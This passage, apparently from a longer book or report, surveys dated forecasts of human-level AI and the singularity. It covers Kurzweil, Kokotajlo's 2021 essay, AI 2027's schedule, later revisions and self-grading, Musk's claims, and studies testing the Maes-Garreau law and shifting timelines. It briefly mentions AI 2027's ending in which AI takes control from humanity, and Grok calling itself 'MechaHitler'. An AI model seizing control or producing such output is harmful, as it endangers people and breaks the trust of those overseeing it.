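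Kurzweil's old score is also still cited. Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil and calls him a mentor, advertised "86% Accuracy" in the title of Diamandis (2026), *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*. Kurzweil had calculated that figure himself in 2010, and Armstrong's volunteers had given him a score half as high in 2013.

Kurzweil has been less consistent about ageing. He expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which it adds at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes. In a 2001 essay he predicted that life expectancy would be rising that fast within ten years. He wrote that it was already rising by almost half a year every year, but in the United States the gain was about 0.2 years. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, and *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) gives Kurzweil's latest estimate as about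 2032. Over 25 years, his predicted date has slipped by about 21 years, from 2011 to 2032. Researchers are testing ways to repair or reprogram ageing cells, but Gefen notes that most of this work is still in cells, animals or early human trials.

Kurzweil's age connects the two forecasts, because he was 78 in 2026 and will be 97 in 2045. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?*, published in November 2026, he talked about people and machines merging but gave no dates.

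## AI 2027 and other forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the 34 volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, published a year-by-year forecast through the end of 2026 in August 2021. Almost all of the period it covers has now passed. *AI 2027*, which he wrote with four colleagues in 2025, reached far more people, but 2027 has not yet begun.

### Kokotajlo's essay of 2021

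In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) imagined how 2022 would go, assumed he was right, imagined 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He made up many details because he could think of nothing more plausible, and he expected real events to diverge quickly from the story. He meant to continue to the singularity, but the essay stops before then and gives no date for superintelligence.

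| Year | What Kokotajlo described | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | OpenAI released ChatGPT that November |
| 2023 | Hype is "insane", the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers the cost within about a year | Broadly right |
| 2024 | Nobody trains much bigger models, the chip shortage eases, the US and China fight over chips, and AI propaganda spreads | Companies trained some bigger models, the shortage got worse, the US had restricted chip exports in 2022, and propaganda mattered much less than he expected |
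| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts, and developers let models work for longer before answering instead of making them bigger | AI played Diplomacy well in 2022, and he was right about the longer working |
| 2026 | AI assistants do useful work, chips are scarce again, and the internet splits into a few political territories | The assistants arrived, chips were scarce, and the internet did not split in this way |

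His co-author, the blogger Scott Alexander, praised this record in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. "He got it all right," Alexander wrote, before conceding that this was not literally true. The exceptions he listed included the dates for chip controls and Diplomacy, and the propaganda that failed to appear. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

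Kokotajlo told Collier that he had overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. He got AI agents about right, but he had expected them to come from training language models on games, and developers instead trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. The essay also mentions in passing that Kamala Harris was elected in 2024, but Donald Trump won that election.

He was more reluctant to give up the propaganda prediction. He suggested that AI might be influencing public opinion as much as he had forecast without anyone noticing, but then agreed that he was "probably just wrong". A reader of the interview disagreed, arguing that the prediction had come true in a less visible form, through flattering chatbots and recommendation systems. Neither idea is absurd, but a prediction can't be counted as successful if nobody can detect the influence it describes.

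Both reviews came from admirers, and neither used a panel of outside graders like Armstrong's. There is also little to compare the essay with. In 2021 Kokotajlo challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed story of their own from that year, and few could. Still, he did well by any ordinary standard. Before ChatGPT existed, he described the progression from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves and then to agents, with roughly the right timing. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

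Collier asked how much this success should make her trust *AI 2027*, parts of which she found implausible. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite," Kokotajlo said. He pointed out that *AI 2027* forecasts fewer years ahead but covers more technological change, including an intelligence explosion. The 2021 essay is good evidence that he understood what companies would do with language models, but much weaker evidence about how fast AI can improve itself, because its story ended before AI began to do so.

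### The sequence in AI 2027

On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, their "best guess" about the arrival of superhuman AI. Their co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and the researchers Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They worked through the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that Kokotajlo had founded after leaving OpenAI. They used the method of the 2021 essay, but this time they finished the story.

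The main character is a fictional American company called OpenBrain, and the story goes roughly like this:

1. In mid-2025 companies sell AI agents that are impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in practice.
2. In late 2025 OpenBrain trains Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research.
3. In 2026 AI takes over much of the work of programming, and the Chinese government gathers its country's AI projects into one.
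4. In early 2027 AI can do all of OpenBrain's programming.
5. Over the rest of 2027 AI takes over the research too, each generation helps to build a better one, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

This scenario describes Good's intelligence explosion and gives months for its events. The story then splits into two endings. In one, AI takes control from humanity. In the other, the result is what AI Futures Project's launch post, *Our first project*, called "utopia (sort of)".

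As of early December 2026, the main date in AI 2027 has not passed. The scenario predicts that superintelligence will arrive more than a year from now. The forecast can be behind or ahead of schedule, but nobody can yet say that it failed.

### Whose year was 2027?

Kokotajlo began the first draft in January 2024, when his median year for AGI was 2027. Lifland said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that the scenario's timing matched that median. But in February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, about how far AI would still be from doing real programming work after it had mastered the standard tests.

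The title stayed the same because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's *modal* year, the year he thought most likely. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 25% in 2027 and 20% in 2028, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 35%, and the median falls in 2028. AI forecasters usually have a mode earlier than their median because AGI could arrive decades after the most likely year but only a few years before it.

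His colleagues expected AGI to take longer. Lifland's median was 2031. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the scenario's supporting timelines forecast, had predicted that superhuman programmers would take about three times as long as the other forecasters thought. Alexander subtitled his announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and admitted that changing the year would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

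So 2027 began as one man's median and was only his mode by the time anyone read it.

### The dates move later

Kokotajlo's estimates had been getting earlier for years before AI 2027 was published. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reconstructs his median as about 2070 in 2018 and about 2050 in early 2020, and records it as 2027 from late 2022. After publication, his median moved later. In the table below, AGI means an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The figures for April 2026 are approximate because the group published the change rather than exact dates.

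| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland changed his estimate in July 2025 because the group had corrected mistakes in its timelines model and because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found in a controlled trial that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when allowed to use AI tools. Kokotajlo revised his in August after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher. That October, FutureSearch defended its own slower forecast by quoting Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who had told an interviewer that "actually making it work" was what stood between current agents and useful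 ones.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The group released a new mathematical model of AI progress at the end of December, and newspaper coverage followed in January.

The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc said that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline, and the Independent and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. Lifland and colleagues replied on 27 January that the articles contained substantial errors. They had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Several journalists had compared the old mode with a new median, which makes any delay look longer. Some had also taken the dates on the group's website for Kokotajlo's own, although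 those dates were based on Lifland's assumptions at the time, as stated on the site.

The group was right about all three errors, and admitted some responsibility for the second because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. But the change was still sizable under the correct comparison. Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later in nine months, and Lifland's about three and a half. In April 2025 Kokotajlo expected to wait roughly three years for AGI, and by January 2026 he expected to wait nearly five. The press could fairly call that a retreat. It was also ordinary updating, since he revised his forecast well before the predicted date, published the numbers and gave reasons.

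### Grading the scenario so far

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast progress had been compared with the scenario. They concluded that progress on these measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

The 65% figure is an average of very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI repairs real software, the group had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, which was about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The company's value reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario.

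Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results first within categories such as revenue and computing power, then across them. This was less flattering than counting every prediction equally, which would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They chose it because they thought equal counting gave too much weight to computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15 predictions.

One important measure was the *time horizon*, the length of programming tasks an AI can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take a skilled person. On this measure, AI was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's 2025 model that matched the scenario. It was moving at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error but is the one a strict grader would use.

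Some of AI 2027's descriptive predictions were easy. Its authors acknowledge that its account of how companies train models to follow written principles was already true when they published it. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors put the real lead at two months at most. It also predicted no more incidents as extreme as a chatbot telling a user to die, unless users provoked them. In July 2025 Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and the authors weren't sure whether to count this because users had partly prompted it.

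They then used the pace to make a new forecast. From April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 33 months. At 65% of the speed, the same events take about 51 months, so superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to mid-2030. Scoring this way risks never counting a late scenario as wrong and only giving it a later date, much as Kurzweil's defenders call him right but late. But the method at least produces a definite new date, and the authors publish the spreadsheet, so anyone can check whether the pace holds.

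In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of this increase may come from a change in which predictions it counted. The group had dropped some older ones, including its inaccurate predictions about mid-2025 software tests, though it had also dropped its late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been accurate. Its largest remaining error was about how important the public would consider AI, at least as measured by the survey it had chosen.

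The group gave its predictions for 2026 mixed grades. It thought its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. It called the next section, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss, because China had apparently not combined its AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority. The scenario put Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's, close to the gap of about seven months in an analysis the group cited. The group had expected the leading company to be secure against criminal gangs and disloyal employees by then, but doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI was.

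### The dates move back

The authors' timelines had been getting shorter for months by the time of that second grading. On 2 April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported new median dates for the arrival of the *automated coder*, an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

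They had two main reasons. Time horizons had kept growing quickly with new models, so Kokotajlo now thought they were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He had also been impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, cutting the requirement to a third brings the date forward by about six months. So perhaps a third of his revision came from changing his mind about the required horizon, and the rest from evidence about how fast horizons were growing.

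The August update added two more ways to estimate the date of the automated coder, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

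All three methods produced similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same person chose the inputs for all of them, and the group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The inputs were also very uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, while Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as something like a lower bound. Starting from 1.04, with the other inputs unchanged, moves the date from May 2028 to spring 2030.

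In the same update, the AI Futures Project specified that all its dates would from then on assume AI developed as fast as was technically possible. Previously, only some of the authors had allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Vinge had excluded catastrophes from his forecast but made no exception for a political decision to stop. Kokotajlo's group added that exception more than a year after publishing the scenario, but before its main date.

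The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had therefore sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and that reality was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI would replace all of a company's human researchers before 2029. By November, every author thought this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

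They said the news had surprised them. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. That could mean that the model was wrong or that METR's estimate was too high, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The group took METR's figure seriously and tried several simpler methods, most of which pointed to 2027, though one gave mid-2028. They also kept their model but discarded every simulated future that did not match the new figure. The remaining futures gave a median of February 2027 for the replacement of human researchers. They warned that they had written quickly and might have made errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

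Not all of their friends and critics followed them. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and its risks, agreed with the direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and thought that many were only now catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He advised against any plan that depended on the crucial events happening, or not happening, in 2027.

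Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) he argued that they supported only half of the forecast. METR had studied whether AI was automating AI research, but not whether an excellent AI researcher would soon lead to an AI that excels at everything else. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence mostly doubt that second step, because an AI might need data from other fields that is slow to collect. Tadepalli also suspected that more computing power for experiments, rather than AI labour, had caused much of the speed-up. His first point is strong. Someone who already expected the second step to be slow had little reason to change their mind, though this doesn't show that it will be slow.

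By late November the disagreement had become a matter of degree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a probability above 50% that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median date for the automation of all work was 2040.

If 2027 ends without the predicted event, the first question will be whether anyone slowed AI development. The forecast assumes no "substantial" slowdown, but the group's November update calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so the group is working to make its own assumption false. A complete pause would leave the forecast untested, and nobody could blame the group for that. A partial pause would be more awkward, because people could argue for years about whether it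 was substantial.

### The title and the text

The text of *AI 2027* expressed more uncertainty than its title. In the introduction, Kokotajlo and colleagues called the story "one of many possible futures", and they stressed their uncertainty elsewhere. But the title gave a single year, and the launch post said that the scenario "projects" the intelligence explosion for late 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and a video about it got millions of views. Most of these visitors and viewers can't have read the supporting forecasts, where the authors' disagreements were easiest to find.

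The story format made this worse, because a story has to happen at a particular time and a detailed one invites the conjunction fallacy, the error for which Yudkowsky had criticised Kurzweil's book. Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier that a fully fleshed-out story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims. He values such stories because writing them exposes gaps in his thinking, an exercise that readers of the finished story don't go through.

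On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the introduction of AI 2027 saying that they did not know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians had been somewhat later. If the note had been there in April, journalists would have had less excuse for their coverage in January 2026. A reader of the group's reply to the press suggested that the group also adopt a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, as intelligence analysts have tried to do.

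The title and publicity did convey more certainty than the text, and the authors partly conceded this. A year later they did something similar, giving their November 2026 update the headline "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", although the article was full of conditions and ranges. The words "after all" also suggest that 2027 had been the prediction all along, an impression they had spent January trying to correct. Newspapers were no more careful when the forecast moved earlier. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) stated in the rest of its headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", ten months after the Guardian had announced a delay.

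### Musk's forecast for 2025

Elon Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI in 2023, gave less detail and a nearer date. In March 2024 he wrote on his social network X that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". That April he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would come "probably next year, within two years", meaning 2025 or early 2026 at the latest. John Clark later quoted this remark to the surviving Extropian lists without its date. In December 2024 Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025.

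He said "probably", which allowed for failure, but he gave no numerical probability and no test for whether the forecast had come true. On any ordinary reading, it had failed by the end of 2025, because the best models were superb at some tasks but still made mistakes that a careful adult would not. The chatbots of 2024 already knew more facts than any person, so the forecast was true by some standards before he made it, but he must have meant something more demanding.

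Four days later, Musk wrote on X, "We have entered the Singularity." He was replying to David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had written that he had done more personal programming projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. Musk added in another post that 2026 was the year of the singularity. He did not mention his forecast for 2025 in either post.

Musk didn't use these posts to claim that the forecast had come true, though they imply that it had, almost on time, if the singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Later in January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 and would be by 2027 at the latest, which implies that it had not happened in 2025. He kept the meaning of the original forecast and moved its date by a year or two. But he stretched the word "singularity"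 to cover a period of very fast progress that began before any machine had surpassed people.

Heads of AI companies have forecast better than some other groups in recent years. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little. Company leaders had expected slightly too much, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Musk's record on this question is worse than that finding suggests, because his forecast was almost a year overdue by December 2026. His revised deadline is the end of 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the *AI 2027* scenario.

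## Do predicted dates keep moving away? Evidence from collections of forecasts

Critics of AI forecasting often say that human-level AI is always about twenty years away, much as Hal Finney told the Extropians in 1997. They also say that forecasters predict it will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Individual forecasters who fit either description are easy to find, so researchers have tested both claims on collections of forecasts.

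### Rescue just in time

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared them with the year each forecaster would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote that the two years matched for every forecaster. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

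Kevin Kelly, the technology writer who had listed Yudkowsky under 2005, revived the idea in 2007 in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He named it after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope. The Maes-Garreau point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true within the lifetime of the person who made it. The Maes-Garreau law says that most favourable predictions about future technology set dates no later than that point. Kelly and a helper charted all the singularity predictions they could find against the forecasters' birth dates. Assuming that everyone lived to 100, half of the predictions put the singularity within the forecaster's lifetime.

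This is a much weaker claim than Maes's. She had found dates bunched around the age of seventy, but a 30-year-old who will live to 100 satisfies Kelly's law with any date in the next seventy years. Even if all the forecasters are generously assumed to live to 100, only half gave dates within their lifetimes, which falls short of the "most" in Kelly's law. Kelly also suggested that people find it hard to picture the world after they are gone, so they place the things they can imagine within their own lifetimes. This explanation has little to do with fear of death.

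People who knew the forecasters found the table unreliable. It listed Nick Bostrom under 2004, although he had spread his probability across the whole century and beyond. It listed Yudkowsky under 2005, which was only the first year of his range, and Marvin Minsky under 2070, although he had also said "5 to 500" years. Kurzweil was listed under 2045, but he expected the technology that would keep him alive to arrive in the preceding decade, and that earlier date is the one that matters if he was hoping to be rescued.

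Correcting Yudkowsky's entry makes little difference to the argument. He would have been in his mid-twenties in 2005 and about forty in 2020, so both dates satisfy Kelly's law and neither fits Maes's pattern. The people missing from the list are a more serious problem. One critic named Stephen Hawking and Martin Rees among those who expected superintelligent AI long after their own deaths, and pointed out that anyone who thinks the singularity is over a century away has little reason to talk about it now. A list of published dates will therefore overrepresent dates within the forecasters' lifetimes, whatever they hope for.

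### Turning 95 predictions into dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, which the Singularity Institute had commissioned. Of these predictions, 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to one date. When a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 became 2017. When a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's answer. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence or some partial form of AI, he used that date unchanged.

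The wording of some forecasts had to be interpreted. "Within thirty years" might mean a range, with a midpoint fifteen years away, or a deadline thirty years away. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, pointed out in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean nearly the same thing, but Armstrong's method could put them fifty years apart. The method can also produce a figure of twenty years that the forecaster never gave, since the midpoint of "within forty years" is twenty years away.

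In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong released the figures and encouraged others to choose their own dates. The collection includes his 2007 forecast that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found that dates in roughly this range were the most common. They mentioned a cynical explanation, that a date twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem important, but nobody can prove it wrong during the current stage of the researcher's career. Still, nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside the range, and forecasters' dates often differed by fifty years.

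They found almost no support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, before or after. If the gaps between predicted AI and expected death had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17% would have fallen in that ten-year window by chance.

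If forecasters all expected AI near the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old should predict a wait about thirty years longer than a 60-year-old does. AI Impacts found almost no relationship between age and predicted wait in its edited version of the collection, with a correlation of −0.017.

In his first write-up, *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong guessed from the forecasters' likely ages that most of them expected AI before they died. That fits Kelly's wording, but it would also be true if mostly young and middle-aged forecasters sincerely thought AI was two or three decades away. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably fails for human-level AI but might hold for mind uploading or the singularity, which could save a forecaster's life more directly. Maes studied uploading, but her data are lost.

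### The mislabelled experts

Armstrong and Sotala also compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts and reported that the two groups' predictions were almost identical, which suggested that expertise was useless for this task. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column showing which forecasters were experts.

The dataset did have a column called "expert authority", one of eight that recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction, and 62 predictions had that label. The column seems to have covered experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on expert opinion. An expert who used a model or gave an argument was therefore counted among the "non-experts". Kurzweil, Good, Moravec, Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that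 they had made a mistake.

Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields. In the table, AGI researchers are people who work specifically on general AI.

| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse" but thought every group except the last still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. However, AGI researchers chose that range twice as often as other AI researchers, perhaps because people who think general AI is close are more likely to work on it.

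AI Impacts found a separate mistake in the study's treatment of failed predictions. Armstrong and Sotala found that the 15 predictions whose dates had passed had waits similar to those in the whole collection, and inferred that recent forecasts probably had the same faults. But predictions with short waits fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine dates have passed: all three from 1980, two from 1990 and one from 2000. The average wait is under 17 years for the failed predictions and 20 for the full set, although forecasters behaved identically in all three years. So if the failed predictions do resemble the full set, forecasters' habits must have changed.

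AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compared older and newer predictions. Those made before 2000 gave dates about as far ahead as those made afterwards, and the correlation between the year a prediction was made and the number of years until its predicted date was only 0.13. But most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of one another, so this is little evidence about the longer history.

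Despite these corrections, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still describe a persistent bias towards dates 15 to 25 years away in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They also report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. In large surveys, AI researchers' forecasts started far above twenty years and approached it quickly. The date by which machines had a 50% chance of beating people at every task was 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2022, according to *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022). In the 2023 survey, which Sarma and colleagues cite, the date was 2047, 24 years away.

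### Who stopped giving dates

The idea that AI has been twenty years away since the 1950s depends on a few famous quotations. Muehlhauser agrees that hype about AI peaked from 1956 to 1973, but he found that people often exaggerate it, as with the remarks attributed to Simon and Minsky. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

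People who published dates in that period were more optimistic. AI Impacts had six public predictions from before 1980, and all six gave waits shorter than 30 years, the median for its whole collection. The chance of that happening at random is one in 64. Even in later decades, public statements gave dates roughly ten years earlier than surveys of similar people. One likely reason, listed in AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, is that short-term predictions are more likely to enter the record.

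After about 1973, few experts discussed the possibility of human-level AI within a few decades. Muehlhauser attributes this partly to the failure of their earlier optimism. The Singularity Institute's collection contains only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on trends in computing power. Companies invested heavily in AI in the early 1980s, but mainly in "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. At a 1984 panel, senior researchers warned their colleagues against promising too much, and the moderator, Drew McDermott, called the collapse he feared an "AI Winter".

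John McCarthy exemplifies this caution. According to Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in ten years. In 1977, four years after that decade ended, McCarthy said that future progress needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that he was unlikely to live to see it proved wrong.

The next wave of forecasts came largely from other people, including the futurists on the Extropians list. Another 23 of the 65 predictions in the edited collection came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The complaint that "they" have been promising AI in twenty years since the 1950s therefore combines predictions made by mostly different people.

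### Postponement or replacement

An average wait can stay the same for two different reasons. Suppose that in 2000 three people, A, B and C, predict AI for 2015, 2020 and 2025. Their average wait is 20 years. In 2010, a new collection of forecasts gives 2025, 2030 and 2035, so the average wait is still 20 years.

| | Dates given in 2000 | Dates given in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Postponement | A 2015, B 2020, C 2025 | A 2025, B 2030, C 2035 |
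| Replacement | A 2015, B 2020, C 2025 | C 2025, D 2030, E 2035 |

In the first case, all three people have postponed their dates by ten years. In the second, nobody has changed their date, but A and B have stopped forecasting, C still says 2025, and D and E are new. The lists of dates are identical, so the dates alone can't distinguish the two cases. Collecting more forecasts doesn't help unless the collector knows who made each one and asks the same people again.

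The difference matters because forecasters postpone a date when it gets too close or passes, while replacement can occur even if everyone who was wrong has quietly given up. The Singularity Institute's collection is poorly suited to finding out which happened, and AI Impacts made its version even less suitable by deleting predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart. Those deletions make sense for counting each opinion once, but they remove many of the revisions that could distinguish postponement from replacement.

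Even clear postponement would not prove that a forecaster was being evasive. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited, will always give it an even chance of arriving within about 20 years, and so should move the date back by one year every year. AI Impacts makes the general point that some reasonable beliefs would still put AI the same number of years away after time had passed. But a constant yearly chance implies that decades of research have brought AI no closer, and hardly any of the forecasters who named dates believed that.

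### Asking the same people again

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, were apparently the first to ask a set of AI researchers for a second forecast. In 2019 they surveyed a new group of researchers and wrote to all 352 people who had answered a similar 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 people's answers to their earlier ones.

The 2019 group gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 group, so the average wait had barely changed, from 42 years to 41. But the 49 people who answered both times had moved their date from 2062 to 2076, a delay of 14 years in a little over three years.

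These figures are weak evidence, however. With only 49 people, the 14-year shift was not statistically significant. The researchers also gave the new group an easier target. They asked it when machines would beat the typical worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while they again asked the 49 when machines would beat people at every task. The easier definition may have made the new group's date earlier and kept the average from moving. Nobody was reacting to a failed prediction either, since 2062 was still more than forty years away.

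The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that a larger panel of 264 experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. About 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point. Because these shifts went in opposite directions, comparing averages would have missed most of them. The institute reports only one round of answers about the date of AGI, in which the superforecasters' median was 2047, or 21 years away. Asking the panel again would provide the evidence that the older collections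 lack.

FutureSearch, a company that contributed to *AI 2027*, charted forecasts over time from 15 people in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026). They include Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dario Amodei and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Each had to have published at least two dated forecasts that gave some indication of uncertainty and used roughly the same definition of AGI. A companion post, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), explains that an aggregate forecast can change solely because different people are forecasting.

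Most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. During 2025 several moved them later, and only Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, moved his earlier. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. So these forecasters did postpone their dates, but they also moved them earlier again within months.

The chart is rough. Its maker had to guess some of the uncertainty ranges, stretched the definition of AGI to include more people, and rounded the forecasts to four dates. Two of the 15 "forecasters", the Metaculus community and FutureSearch, are groups whose membership can change, which is the problem the chart was meant to avoid. The individuals read one another's work, so changes in their forecasts are not independent.

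The chart also omits anyone who named a year once and never forecast again, because it requires two forecasts from each person. It can therefore show how often active forecasters postpone their dates, but not how many people stop forecasting after they are wrong. Its dates run from 2026 to 2046, so almost all of them were still in the future in April 2026.

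## How the responses compare with those of religious groups

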